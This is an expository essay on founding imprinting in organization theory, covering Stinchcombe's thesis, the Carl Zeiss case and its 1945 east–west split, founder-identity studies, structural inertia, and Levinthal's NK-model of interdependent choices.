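# Founding Imprinting: How Founders' Original Strategies Persist in Organizations

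## What founding imprinting is

Founding imprinting is the thesis that an organization takes on features of its surroundings when it starts and keeps them long after the surroundings have changed. The lasting feature, called the imprint, may be a way of dividing up work, a hiring habit, a strategy, or a shared idea of what the organization is for. Founding conditions are the technology, economy, institutions, people, beliefs and money present at the start. The thesis holds that these conditions cause later differences between organizations, so two firms that do the same work in the same market today may differ because one began in 1890 and the other in 1990.

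### Stinchcombe's puzzle

The idea comes from the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, whose chapter *Social Structure and Organizations* in the 1965 *Handbook of Organizations* (reprinted 2000) examined how society shapes the organizations within it. He used "social structure" to mean any stable characteristic of the society outside an organization. He defined an organization as a set of stable social relations that people deliberately create to keep pursuing specific goals. This definition includes armies and political parties but excludes families and committees that exist for one election campaign.

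Organizations of a given type tend to appear in a burst and then change slowly, and the next burst in the same field usually brings a different type. An industry's workforce in the mid-twentieth century therefore roughly indicated when the industry had begun. Farming, which is older than any factory, still relied on self-employed owners and their families. Industries that arose after the managerial revolution, when salaried managers replaced owners in running firms, had large administrative staffs with many professionals.

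American university fraternities, which are student social clubs, were founded in three waves: at northern colleges before the Civil War, in the South just after it, and in the early twentieth century, when students excluded from the older fraternities set up their own. The southern wave shows how conditions at a particular time can create an opportunity for founders. According to Sigma Chi's *History of Fraternities*, conditions in the South were so uncertain after the war that the northern fraternities did not return all at once, so students started new ones. Three began at the Virginia Military Institute alone, in 1865, 1867 and 1869.

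Stinchcombe explained the differences at birth by arguing that founders have to build with what their society offers them. The fullest illustration is the urban construction industry. *Social Structure and the Founding of Organizations* (1986), a version of the argument in Stinchcombe's selected papers, traces the industry to European cities before the industrial revolution. Its specialized craftsmen, subcontractors for each craft, craft unions and contracts between builder and customer depend on people living close together, guilds or something like them training workers outside the family, courts enforcing contracts, and laborers being free to change employers. Agrarian societies normally lacked these conditions. The craft form developed in the cities, which had them, and survived the arrival of the factory.

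Stinchcombe argued that such forms last because they still work and because they become institutionalized. People come to regard them as the proper way to do things, and some acquire a stake in keeping them. In the encyclopedia entry *Imprinting*, Mezias (2016) lists tradition, vested interests and ideology as the forces that make change difficult, especially once an organization has done well enough to survive.

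These two reasons have very different implications. If craft subcontracting lasts only because it is the best way to put up a one-off building, a founder with no knowledge of the past would choose it today, and when the industry began does not explain its present form. History has a separate effect only where founders starting today would not choose the same form. Stinchcombe thought both reasons applied to construction but did not measure how much each contributed.

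Researchers took up the thesis seriously only in the 1980s. Kipping and Üsdiken (2014) review the early tests in *History in Organization and Management Theory*. James Baron, Frank Dobbin and P. Devereaux Jennings examined how American industries controlled their workers between 1935 and 1946, and found that each industry's methods matched the period in which it began. John Kimberly had already applied the argument to single organizations in 1975, in a study of American organizations for people with disabilities. Whether they focused on production or rehabilitation depended on whether they opened before or after the end of the Second World War.

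### From young birds to organizations

Later writers, not Stinchcombe, borrowed the word "imprinting" from the study of animal behavior. In 1873 the British naturalist Douglas Spalding reported that newly hatched chicks will follow the first moving thing they see. He also kept a few chicks hooded until they were nearly four days old, and they fled from him in terror when the hoods came off. In 1911 the German zoologist Oskar Heinroth described a similar attachment in incubator-hatched goslings, which took to people instead of geese. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz made the phenomenon famous in the 1930s under the name *Prägung*, German for stamping or coining. Marquis (2019), in *Theorizing Historical Processes*, recounts the best-known demonstration, in which Lorenz put goslings in a box, away from both their mother and himself. When they came out, each followed whichever of the two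 it had met first after hatching.

Organization theorists took two ideas from this work: a short period of openness and an effect that outlasts it. The analogy fails on how the imprint is acquired, because a gosling attaches itself to whatever is there, whereas founders select elements from their surroundings and combine them. In *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting*, Favero, Finotto and Moretti (2016) therefore object to the common image of an environment that "stamps" itself on a new organization, which they say makes a historical process seem automatic and hides the people involved. They draw on Victoria Johnson's 2007 study of the Paris Opera, which Pierre Perrin founded in 1669 with the backing of Louis XIV. In Johnson's account, Perrin selected elements from the world of his time, and powerful supporters and opponents influenced his choices.

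Founders can choose their surroundings, which also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If an entrepreneur who likes strict hierarchy settles in a town full of strictly run firms and builds another, the firm will resemble its surroundings. But both the location and the structure come from the taste of the entrepreneur, who might have built the same firm anywhere. Lorenz's work with goslings doesn't have this problem because he decided what each gosling would see.

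### The definition and its parts

Marquis and András Tilcsik's 2013 review of the field, *Imprinting*, gives a working definition with three parts. First, an organization goes through a brief sensitive period in which it is unusually open to outside influence. Second, it develops characteristics during that period that reflect prominent features of its surroundings. Third, those characteristics persist even though the surroundings change significantly.

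A study of American banks by Marquis and Zhi Huang (2010) fits all three. The sensitive period was each bank's founding. The prominent feature was state law, since some states restricted new branches much more tightly than others. A bank that started where branches were easy to open had reason to learn how to run distant offices. The change was deregulation, which from 1978 made it possible for banks to buy others across state lines. Banks' acquisitions still varied with the branching rules in force in their home states when they were founded, even though those rules no longer determined what a bank could do. The imprint is the skill at managing distant offices, which banks put to a new use in acquisitions that the founders could not have planned.

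"Surroundings" now covers more than Stinchcombe meant by it. Favero and colleagues report that a 2015 review by Zeki Simsek and others counted individuals, groups and existing organizations as sources of imprints alongside the wider environment, so a founder's own beliefs now qualify. Researchers also accept that organizations can pass through later sensitive periods, such as a stock-market listing. Both extensions are reasonable, but they make the thesis easier to confirm. With enough possible influences and periods to choose from, a researcher who starts from a present-day feature will nearly always find something in the past that matches it.

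### Other ways in which the past lasts

Imprinting differs from path dependence, though scholars often use the terms interchangeably. In path dependence, early events, often small ones, shape later outcomes because each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the layout prevailed without being the most efficient one. As more people learned it, manufacturers had more reason to build QWERTY machines, which in turn gave more people a reason to learn it.

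Marquis compares the two processes with each other and with a third, the cohort effect:

| | Imprinting | Path dependence | Cohort effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the influence starts | Prominent features of the surroundings | Unsystematic events, often chance | A mixture of everything a generation meets |
| When it forms | A short sensitive period | A long chain of events | Shared experience over a whole life |
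| Weight of the starting conditions | Very strong | Weak | Fairly strong |
| What sustains it | Members absorb it as the normal way | Each step reinforces the next | Shared memory |
| Strength over time | Stable, but may decline | Grows | Constant |

The row on starting conditions matters most for distinguishing imprinting from path dependence. In *Organizational Path Dependence*, Schreyögg and Sydow (2011) point out that an imprint is more or less fully formed from the beginning, while nobody can tell at the outset where a path will lead. On the imprinting view, someone who knew all of a bank's founding conditions could predict its later habits, while on the path-dependence view they would also need to know what happened in between. Schreyögg and Sydow also argue, with some force, that imprinting research leaves it "quite unclear" why the original features continue to have an influence.

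The two processes can also run one after the other. On early typewriters, the metal arms that carried the letters fell back slowly and collided when someone typed fast. If inventors arranged the keys to reduce these collisions, the layout began as a response to the technology of its day, much as an imprint does, and the self-reinforcement came afterwards. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, make a similar point about the VHS videocassette's victory over Sony's rival format, which Matsushita set off by deliberately securing films from the big Hollywood studios. They also warn that if path dependence means only that history matters, then every decision in every organization is path dependent, and the term explains nothing.

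A cohort effect is a difference between groups of organizations that comes from when they were founded. Imprinting is one of several possible causes. For example, Xueguang Zhou and Wei Zhao found that Chinese organizations founded from 1949 to 1979 promoted people by different rules from those founded from 1980 to 1994. This difference could be an imprint of the planned economy, or it could have arisen because officials kept treating the older organizations differently for decades. Marquis uses "cohort effect" more narrowly, for a similarity that a generation develops through experiences it continues to share.

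Imprinting is also hard to distinguish from the effects of age. In a survey from a single year, the oldest organizations are also the ones founded earliest, so their peculiarities could come from either their age or their origins. To separate the two, researchers have to follow several founding cohorts over time and compare them at the same age.

Marquis and Qiao (2025) have since proposed a finer classification in *History Matters for Organizations*. They divide the past into short "junctures", when organizations acquire structures, routines and cultures, and longer periods in which the influence of a juncture may strengthen, hold steady or weaken. Combining the two gives six types, including imprinting, path dependence, the cohort effect and "inertial decay". The scheme is useful because researchers who apply it must examine what happened between the founding and the present, whereas much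 of the earlier work compared only those two points.

Structural inertia, the tendency of an organization's central features to change more slowly than its environment, can keep an imprint in place but does not create one. For example, a company that adopts a bonus scheme in its thirtieth year and cannot get rid of it in its fiftieth shows inertia but not founding imprinting, because the scheme did not come from its founding.

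Selective survival is the most troublesome alternative explanation, because it can produce a difference between generations that did not exist at founding. Suppose 100 firms start in 1950, half organized around crafts and half around a central office, and another 100 start in 1980 in the same proportions. A slump in 1970 destroys 40 of the centralized firms and 10 of the craft firms. If all the younger firms survive, then in 1990, 80 percent of the older generation use the craft form, against 50 percent of the younger. Conditions in 1950 would seem to have favored the craft form, even though the founders of 1950 and 1980 made identical choices.

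### What a convincing test needs

A good test of imprinting needs a measure of founding conditions that does not depend on the outcome, such as laws, census returns or documents from the time. Founders' recollections are weaker evidence, because people who know how an organization turned out tend to remember a beginning that fits. The environment must also have changed since the founding, because a feature that persists in unchanged surroundings may still suit them. The feature must be measured at least twice to show that it persisted, and the sample must include organizations that failed.

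Leaving out the failures leads to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from organizations that still exist while ignoring those that do not. Suppose 100 firms start with the same strategy. Their market changes, after which 60 keep the strategy and 40 drop it. The true rate of persistence is 60 percent. What a researcher sees later depends on which firms have died in the meantime:

| | Kept the strategy | Dropped it | Apparent persistence |
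|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 firms | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Survivors, if change is dangerous (15 keepers and 30 changers fail) | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| Survivors, if staying put is dangerous (45 keepers and 10 changers fail) | 15 | 30 | 33% |

A study that includes only surviving firms may therefore exaggerate the influence of founding or miss most of it, and the researcher cannot tell from those firms alone which error they have made.

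There are probably many missing cases. Stinchcombe's chapter is at least as well known for the "liability of newness", the claim that new organizations fail more often than old ones. Aldrich and Yang (2012), in *What Did Stinchcombe Really Mean*, summarize his reasoning that a new organization has to manage relations among strangers, assemble resources quickly and cope with a difficult environment, all at once. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The Liability of Newness" Revisited*, argue that later tests did not match what Stinchcombe had proposed, and that the form and causes of the liability remain open. Failure rates also vary with founding conditions. Research that Kipping and Üsdiken review links starting in a crowded market to a higher failure rate for the rest of an organization's life.

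Few studies meet every requirement. The bank study is strong on independence, because the branching rules are on public record, and on change, because deregulation has a date. Its evidence of persistence is weaker, because the banks' skill at running distant offices has to be inferred from acquisitions made long afterwards. It also has the survival problem, because only banks that lasted until deregulation could take advantage of it. A project on Silicon Valley start-ups by Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton relied partly on retrospective interviews, and Kipping and Üsdiken advise caution about its early findings on persistence because none of the firms was more than ten years old at the time.

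## How founders' choices become lasting features of an organization

A founder's idea lasts after the founder leaves only if other people keep acting on it. The founder must first have an idea of how the organization should work, which researchers call a blueprint even if it is unwritten. Someone then has to put it into practice, often when a cheaper or quicker option is available. Employees have to learn it and teach it to people who never met the founder. Large comparisons of firms seldom record these steps, so the evidence comes mainly from close studies of a few organizations.

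### Two blueprints at Zeiss

An archival study in *Administrative Science Quarterly* follows the German optics firm Carl Zeiss from 1846, when its founder opened a workshop in Jena, to German reunification in 1990. It traces the firm's lasting features to two blueprints: the firm should make very precise instruments, and it should design them from scientific theory.

Both ideas fit the founder's training. According to the biography published by ZEISS, Carl Zeiss began an apprenticeship with a Jena court mechanic in 1834 and also enrolled at the university, where he attended lectures on algebra, geometry, experimental physics and optics. He then worked in Stuttgart, Darmstadt, Vienna and Berlin for seven years. None of his references from those years came from a specialist in optical instruments, so he was a mechanic by trade who had learned optics mostly in Jena.

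The workshop practiced precision almost from the start, but science-based design took much longer. In *The Company's History of ZEISS*, Mühlfriedel and Hellmuth (1996) describe how the firm began in 1847 with simple microscopes, little more than strong magnifying glasses. Scientists increasingly wanted compound microscopes, whose objectives contain several lenses. Craftsmen built these by trying different lenses together until they found a combination that worked, as Wimmer explains in *Vom Handwerk zur Wissenschaft*. Zeiss held back because he was convinced there must be a scientific way to determine each part. Competition forced him to adopt the trial-and-error method in 1857, and his firm sold instruments built that way for roughly fifteen years, although he wanted to replace the method.

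In the second half of the 1860s he persuaded Ernst Abbe, a physics lecturer at the University of Jena, to work on the problem. Abbe first changed how the workshop operated, proposing that it test lenses during production with measuring instruments he had developed and separate the optical work from the mechanical work. He then spent five years on the theory. He found that a microscope cannot show details smaller than about half the wavelength of light, and he derived the "sine condition", a formula that a lens system must satisfy to give a sharp image around its central axis. Microscopes based on this theory soon won international recognition, and Abbe became a partner in 1876.

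These dates do not fit easily with a strict theory of founding. Zeiss may have believed in science-based design in 1846, but the firm did not practice it for more than twenty years. Perhaps Abbe's arrival opened a new sensitive period, or perhaps Zeiss had to wait for someone who could carry out his idea. Both readings are plausible, but both extend the founding into the firm's third decade. Accounts of Zeiss's early convictions may also reflect hindsight, since science later made the firm famous. His recruitment of a physicist is better evidence of what he believed, because he did it before anyone knew whether it would work.

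### How the blueprints reached employees

The Zeiss study identifies four means of transmission: early decisions, teaching, role modeling and formal rules.

An early decision can shape how people work without changing what they believe. After Abbe's reorganization, a new employee joined either the optical or the mechanical side and learned the job as it was organized there. Zeiss also followed the botanist Matthias Schleiden's advice to concentrate on microscopes, which gave the firm scientific customers, who could tell a good instrument from a poor one. Employees therefore had a reason to be precise, whatever they thought of the founder's ideals.

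The ZEISS archive offers unusually good evidence of how a founder's teaching can persist, with short biographies of everyone the firm hired up to 1889. The mechanics came from all over Germany, and some stayed only briefly. The opticians, whom Zeiss at first trained himself, came from the region and usually stayed until they stopped working. A man who learned the trade from him at 20 in 1870 could still have been training others in 1910, twenty-two years after Zeiss died. The opticians may have stayed because their families lived nearby rather than because of anything he taught them, but their long service gave them time to teach his methods to people he never met.

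Role modeling means that employees copy what they see the founder do. Abbe built refractometers, which measure how strongly a material bends light, for his own research, and the firm later developed them into a product line with its own department. An employee who watched this happen could have concluded that research and product development belonged together. A century later, it is hard to establish whether anyone did, because people seldom write down what they learn by watching. In *The Genesis and Metamorphosis of Novelty Imprints* (2020), a study of how new ventures come to have innovative business models, Yuliya Snihur and Christoph Zott also point to early mentoring and role modeling as ways founders pass on their approach. Drawing on earlier research, Bryant (2014) argues that a founding team's shared outlook enters a venture's culture through repeated feedback.

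Abbe wrote the formal rules. He knew that the division of the physicist Joseph von Fraunhofer's estate had ruined the Munich optical institute Fraunhofer once ran, which had been a leader in the field. To protect the Jena firm from this, Abbe created the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889, a year after Zeiss's death, and transferred his own share of the business to it in 1891. The founding document had 17 paragraphs. According to the Carl Zeiss Foundation's *Statute*, the fuller version of 1896 had 122, and every employee received a copy.

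This statute specified what kind of business the firms could conduct and how they could use their profits, part of which went to research at the University of Jena. It also gave employees enforceable rights, including a minimum wage, a share of profits and a pension. ZEISS's *Ernst Abbe* also lists sick pay and, from 1900, an eight-hour day. Demel's *In Good Company?* describes all this as Abbe writing his personal values into the company's governance. The most explicit imprint at Zeiss therefore came from a man who joined about twenty years after the founding.

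However, a firm's founding documents cannot show on their own how it later behaved. Abbe's statute did not stop the firm from using forced labor during the Second World War. The historian Johannes Bähr, in an excerpt printed with Mühlfriedel and Hellmuth's history, cites a list of 8,081 forced laborers who worked at the Zeiss factory between 1940 and 1945. In October 1944, forced laborers made up 29 percent of the workforce.

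### Structure, behavior and products

The Zeiss study also distinguishes three kinds of lasting imprint. A structural imprint is a way of dividing work and authority, such as the split between optical and mechanical production. A behavioral imprint is a way of working, such as calculating a lens system before building it. A product imprint is a quality of what the firm makes, which at Zeiss was the high precision of its instruments.

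The distinction is useful because these features can change independently. When the Treaty of Versailles restricted German armaments after the First World War, Zeiss began making devices to measure screw threads, tools and gears. The products were new, but they drew on the same skill in precision work. In 1965, the East German state turned the Jena firm into a combine, a large group of state enterprises, and assigned research to the individual enterprises. This would have looked like a major change on an organization chart, but the archive pages of ZEISS show that the laboratories kept their names, tasks and building, and that their informal ways of working hardly changed.

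Product imprints are the hardest to attribute to a founder. A firm that makes precise microscopes in 1960 may do so because scientists pay for them. The surviving records also let historians reconstruct what Zeiss sold more completely than how its employees worked. The firm's archive has nearly all of its sales literature up to 1945, except for some brochures for military instruments. Its other early papers are whatever survived the war, the American confiscations and the Soviet dismantling of the works.

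### The break of 1945

The end of the Second World War provides the closest thing to an experiment in the firm's history. American troops occupied the Jena works from April to June 1945 and seized patents, design documents and special equipment. Before they handed the area over to the Soviet army, they also took people. The *Administrative Science Quarterly* study counts 77 key staff who moved west. A Zeiss brochure reproduced by Pacific Rim Camera gives 126 men, taken with their families in army trucks on June 24 and 25, but that figure includes employees of the glassmaker Schott. In 1946 the group in the west founded a new company, based in the small town of Oberkochen. By 1953 there were two rival Zeiss firms, which had started with very different resources:

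| | Oberkochen (west) | Jena (east) |
|---|---|---|
| People | Key staff from Jena | Most of the workforce, without many of its leaders |
| Patents and design documents | Seized in 1945 | Seized in 1945 |
| Site | New | Original, but Soviet forces removed the production equipment in 1946–47 |
| Ownership | Foundation, re-established in 1949 | State, from 1948 |
| Economy | Market | Planned |

The western firm rebuilt much of the old structure even though it no longer had the Jena buildings, machines or drawings. This appears to be strong evidence that an imprint can survive the loss of almost everything physical.

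But the people who moved west carried the old practices with them. Managers and engineers who had worked together for years would probably organize a new optics company in the way they knew. Their success shows that a small part of the workforce was enough to reproduce the structure, but not that the organization could preserve its habits without them. They also had help from the old firm. Managers in Jena supported the new company and approved its use of the Zeiss name, and *In cooperation with science*, published by the German patent office (DPMA), reports that the two factories cooperated closely until East Germany's government ended the cooperation in 1953.

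The foundation, a prominent part of the old Zeiss structure, also returned for a reason that had little to do with habit. After the East German authorities nationalized the Jena works in 1948, the managers in Oberkochen feared that the Americans would confiscate the Zeiss assets in the western zones. Mühlfriedel and Hellmuth explain that the managers' immediate motive for working so hard to re-create the foundation in the west, on Abbe's model, was to protect those assets legally.

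The evidence from the 1970s and 1980s is a better test of whether the imprint could outlast the people who carried it than the speed of the reconstruction in the 1940s. Someone who was 45 in 1945 turned 65 in 1965, and even a 20-year-old turned 65 in 1990, when the study ends. Any prewar practice the western firm still followed then must have passed to people who had never worked in prewar Jena.

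The eastern and western Zeiss firms both resumed the traditional range of products and moved into new fields such as electron microscopes. Their products became so similar that the firms competed abroad and fought over the Zeiss name until they reached an agreement in 1971. Because the firms operated under very different economic systems, this similarity is better evidence for a common imprint than the western firm's history alone. However, both firms followed the same advances in science and sold to similar customers, which could also explain the similarity. An optics company with no connection to Zeiss would make a good control. If it had developed the same products and way of working, the founders' influence would explain little of the similarity between the two Zeiss firms.

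A single case like this can show that a sequence of steps occurred, and it can refute a claim that something is indispensable. Zeiss shows that a firm can rebuild an old structure on a new site, but not how often founders' ideas last, particularly since researchers can follow Zeiss for 144 years only because it survived that long. Fraunhofer's institute also combined physics with precision instrument-making. A study of founders whose firms broke up in the same way might find that few of their blueprints lasted.

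### Bargaining with powerful outsiders

Founders rarely shape an organization alone. Even Abbe had to convince his business partners that the company would do better without personal owners. A ministry in Weimar also had to confirm the founding deed before the foundation could legally exist (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2024).

Outsiders had much more influence at the Paris Opera, the subject of a historical case study by Victoria Johnson. Its founder, the poet Perrin, needed the king's permission to stage opera in French. In 1669 Louis XIV granted him a twelve-year privilege to set up opera "academies" that would perform for a paying public. The crown was then sponsoring academies in several arts and sciences, so the title brought Perrin's company prestige and a connection to the court. But the company had to support itself through ticket sales, like any commercial theater. Johnson traces this mixture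 to Perrin's bargaining with his powerful supporters and opponents.

Perrin, the Opera's founder, fell into debt and went to prison, and the composer Jean-Baptiste Lully took over the privilege in 1672. The company remained both a royal academy and a commercial theater. Perrin had been there for only three years and had little time to teach or set an example, so his personal influence is unlikely to have kept the arrangement in place. However, Louis XIV was still on the throne and gave Lully a new grant, so the academy form may have survived in those years simply because the king still wanted it. Only its survival under later regimes can count as evidence of an imprint.

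Studies of this kind can recover the alternatives a founder considered and gave up, which a comparison of founding dates cannot. They also make it harder to say whose imprint an organization carries. If a patron insists on a feature and the founder accepts it to get permission or money, later members may remember it as the founder's vision.

### How founders see themselves

Founders also differ in how firmly they hold to a blueprint once it runs into trouble. Zuzul and Tripsas (2020), in *Start-up Inertia versus Flexibility*, compared four early entrants to the air taxi market, which offers short, on-demand trips in small aircraft. Two of the firms kept experimenting and adapting, while the other two reinforced their original concepts even as the market shifted and their performance declined.

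Zuzul and Tripsas trace the difference to how the founders saw themselves. Those who resisted change thought of themselves as revolutionaries, while those who accepted it thought of themselves as discoverers. This makes sense because a founder who has promised to transform an industry with a particular idea gives up part of being a revolutionary by changing the idea. A founder who set out to discover what customers want can see a change of plan as progress.

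The study was inductive, meaning the researchers developed their explanation from the cases instead of testing one they already had. With only four firms, a pattern can easily arise by coincidence. Suppose two of the four founders are revolutionaries and two of the four firms resist change, but the two facts are unrelated. There are six ways to choose two firms out of four, so the revolutionaries will run exactly the two resistant firms one time in six. Now suppose researchers consider ten unrelated traits, each shared by two of the founders. The chance that at least one trait matches the resistant firms perfectly is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84 percent. Interviews and documents can make an explanation more credible than this calculation implies, because they may show a founder rejecting a change and giving the reason. But testing the pattern would require a new set of firms.

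Founders may also describe their identity to fit a decision they have already made. A founder who has just changed the business plan has good reason to describe herself as a discoverer, and one who has refused to change it may prefer to call herself a revolutionary. To show that identity came first, researchers need statements that founders made before market conditions worsened.

In *Darwinians, Communitarians, and Missionaries*, Fauchart and Gruber studied 49 founders of firms that made sports equipment and identified three pure types. Darwinians want to build a profitable and competitive business, communitarians want to serve a community they belong to, and missionaries want to advance a cause. The key decisions founders made when they created their firms differed systematically by type. This supports the link between a founder's identity and a firm's early choices across far more cases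 than the air taxi study. To find out whether those choices last after the founder leaves, researchers would have to return to the same firms under their next leaders.

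## Why early choices are hard to undo

Some founders resist change because of how they see themselves, but early choices also persist under leaders whose self-image isn't tied to them. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that changing an organization's central features is itself dangerous. In 1997 the management scholar Daniel Levinthal showed that early choices can last even when an organization can change them without penalty, if they depend on one another.

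### Reliability and the cost of change

Hannan and Freeman argued that organizations are more likely to survive if they can perform the same way every time and explain what happened when something goes wrong. People who rely on an organization, such as airline passengers and bank depositors, expect both.

An organization becomes reliable by repeating its routines. If nurses follow the same steps at every change of shift, they don't have to work out each time who gives which medicine, and their colleagues can plan around them. But changing a routine also disrupts the work of people who depend on it, and the organization becomes less reliable while everyone learns the new way. Because reliable organizations are more likely to survive, the survivors tend to be hard to change, a property called structural inertia. Inertia is therefore a by-product of success and not necessarily a sign of bad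 management.

A population of organizations can become more inert even if no single organization does. Suppose five organizations have inertia scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the two least inert fail. The median rises from 3 to 4, although no survivor has changed. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) proved that, under their assumptions, median inertia rises over time in a population with no new entrants. Selection for inertia is stronger when an organization's design is more intricate and when its members cannot easily see how the parts connect.

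Hannan and Freeman also ranked four core features by how hard they are to change, starting with the hardest:

1. Mission, or what the organization is for.
2. Form of authority, or who may give orders and on what basis.
3. Core technology, including employees' skills.
4. Marketing strategy, or how the organization deals with outsiders.

The ranking is plausible in many cases, but it depends on assumptions about how much conflict, cost and disruption each change causes (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006). For example, a charity hospital can change its advertising without changing how it treats patients, but if it starts to operate for profit, donors may stop giving and some of the staff may leave. Hannan, Baron and colleagues argue that a change affects the core when it challenges an established identity, because it confuses and often angers people inside and outside the organization. Research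 on Silicon Valley start-ups has measured such harm from changes of employment blueprint.

Dobrev, Kim and Carroll (2003), in *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, found that the process of changing the core raised the hazard of failure among American carmakers from 1885 to 1981. They separated this process effect from the content effect of a change. When a carmaker moves from luxury cars to cheap ones, the content effect depends on whether its new market is better or worse than the old one. The process effect comes from the disruption of retraining workers and replacing machinery.

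This is stronger evidence than a comparison of survivors, but the carmakers did not change at random. A firm that is losing customers has more reason to change and is also more likely to fail whether or not it changes, so change may look more dangerous than it is.

Researchers also disagree about which features are core. Dobrev and colleagues cite one study that treated replacing a chief executive as peripheral and another that treated replacing an editor-in-chief as core. They prefer to call a change core if it forces many further changes that nobody planned. That definition is sensible, but the theory becomes circular if researchers identify core changes by the disruption they cause, because those changes are then disruptive by definition. To avoid this, researchers need to measure how closely a feature is connected to others before the organization changes it.

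### Levinthal's model of interdependent choices

Levinthal's *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997) adapts the NK model, which the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman devised to study interactions between genes. The model represents an organization as a list of N yes/no choices, so ten choices allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible forms. A single number, K, sets how closely the choices are connected.

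Each choice makes a contribution that depends on its own setting and on the settings of K other choices. K can be anything from 0 to N − 1. The organization's payoff is the average contribution:

F(x) = (1/N) Σ fᵢ(xᵢ and K other choices)

Here x is the whole list of choices, xᵢ is the setting of choice i, fᵢ is its contribution, and the sum runs over all N choices.

The contributions are random numbers. In the standard version, which Altenberg (1997) describes in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, a computer draws a number between 0 and 1 for each combination of the settings that affect a choice's contribution. If K is 2, three settings matter, so the computer draws 2³, or eight, numbers for each choice. Changing any of the three replaces the contribution with an unrelated number. Researchers can therefore control how much the choices interact without deciding in advance which form is best.

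Organizations in the model improve by local search. An organization looks at the forms that differ from its own in one choice, moves to one with a higher payoff, and repeats this until no single change helps. The form where it stops is called a peak, and the full set of payoffs is called a landscape. Much better forms may exist, but they differ from the peak in more than one choice.

When K is 0, the starting point does not affect where an organization ends up. Each choice has a better setting regardless of the others, so every correction raises the payoff and all organizations arrive at the same form. An organization that starts with ten random choices will have about five right, and it will keep those and change the rest.

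When K is N − 1, changing one choice gives every contribution a new random value, so neighboring forms have unrelated payoffs. Each form is as likely as any of its N neighbors to have the highest payoff in the group, so its chance of being a peak is 1/(N + 1). The expected number of peaks is therefore 2ᴺ/(N + 1), or about 93 for ten choices. Altenberg estimates that an organization makes roughly ln(N − 1) changes on average before it stops, which is about two for ten choices. Around eight of the ten founding choices therefore remain, only because no single change would raise the payoff.

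The formula also shows how much depends on the way choices are grouped. Suppose each of the ten choices interacts with every other choice in its own group and with none outside it. Multiplying the expected number of peaks in each group gives the total:

| Grouping of ten choices | K | Expected number of peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate choices | 0 | 1 |
| Five pairs | 1 | 4 |
| Two groups of five | 4 | 28 |
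| One group of ten | 9 | 93 |

When K is small, the highest peaks share many settings, so organizations that start differently may still end up much alike. This resemblance decreases as K rises.

In Levinthal's simulations, an organization's founding form had a lasting effect on its later form when the fitness landscape had several peaks, because its starting position influenced which peak it reached. Selection also affected which forms were common after organizations had adapted.

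These results suggest how the differences Stinchcombe described between generations of organizations could last. If founders in the same period build with similar materials, they start in similar positions and are likely to reach the same peaks. Founders in a later period start elsewhere and may reach different ones. The two generations could then remain different even if they face the same market and have no loyalty to their pasts. This is one answer to the complaint that imprinting research does not explain why original features keep their influence.

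### A workshop with three choices

An imaginary instrument workshop illustrates this. Its founder has to choose a method, a staff and a source of funding, and decides to fit parts by trial and error, employ craftsmen and rely on customers' deposits. This combination is written as 000. The alternatives are to calculate designs in advance, employ engineers and take money from investors.

At founding, 000 paid 10, more than any other form. Customers' needs have since changed, and it now pays 6. The table gives the current payoff of every form, along with a second landscape in which the choices are independent:

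| Form | What the workshop has switched | Payoff if choices interact | Payoff if choices are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| 100 | Method | 4 | 7 |
| 010 | Staff | 5 | 7 |
| 001 | Funding | 4 | 7 |
| 110 | Method and staff | 7 | 8 |
| 101 | Method and funding | 6 | 8 |
| 011 | Staff and funding | 6 | 8 |
| 111 | Method, staff and funding | 9 | 9 |

If the choices interact, any single change lowers the workshop's payoff from 6. Its craftsmen cannot do the calculations, so switching the method alone reduces the payoff to 4. Engineers can fit parts by hand, but less well than craftsmen, so switching the staff alone reduces it to 5. Investors want growth that a craft workshop cannot deliver, so switching the funding alone reduces it to 4. Under local search, the workshop therefore stays at 6, even though another form has a payoff of 9.

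The least costly way out is to hire engineers first, then switch to calculated designs, and then bring in investors. The workshop goes from 000 to 010, 110 and 111, and its payoff goes from 6 to 5, 7 and 9. If each stage lasts a year, it earns 21 over three years, compared with 18 if it changes nothing. It is 1 behind after the first year, level after the second and ahead after the third. But if the workshop needs 5.5 a year to pay its bills and has no savings, it will close before it can benefit.

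Performance can fall a long way before local search leads to any change. When the payoff of 000 drops from 10 to 6, the workshop does not move, because no neighboring option has a higher payoff. If the payoff dropped to 4.9, hiring engineers would become an improvement, and further improvements would then lead to 9, so the workshop would end up better off than it was at 6. This may be one reason some organizations change only in a crisis.

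A rival that started as 010, differing from the original workshop in only one founding choice, would now earn 5, less than the workshop's 6. But if the rival always made the best single change available, it would reach 9 in two steps, while the workshop would stay at 6.

When the choices are independent, the payoff is 6 plus 1 for each choice the workshop switches. In the model, K is 0, and each choice contributes 6 if the workshop leaves it alone and 9 if it switches it. The workshop again starts at 6 and can reach 9, but now every switch raises the payoff, in any order. The possible gain is 3 on both landscapes, so the size of the gain alone cannot explain why an organization fails to change.

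### When the environment shifts

Levinthal also examined what happens when the environment changes. *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* reports that tightly coupled organizations, whose choices depend heavily on one another, failed at high rates. Loosely coupled organizations could adapt effectively through local search.

Suppose a new law changes only how much an organization's funding choice contributes to its payoff. If K is 0, the best settings of the other choices stay the same, so the organization needs to change at most its funding. If K is N − 1, that contribution also depends on every other choice, so the law can change the payoff of every possible form. Adapting may then require several changes, some of which don't help until the organization has made the others.

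Levinthal found that successful reorientations, or large changes of form, were strongly associated with survival in tightly coupled organizations but not in loosely coupled ones, because gradual improvement worked well enough there.

The word "successful" matters here. If an organization with ten fully interdependent choices is on a typical peak and changes several of them at random, the new form has only a one in twelve chance of being better. Levinthal's result does not show that bold change is generally wise, and it is compatible with Hannan and Freeman's claim that core change is dangerous. After a shift in the environment, a tightly coupled organization may be in danger whether it changes or not.

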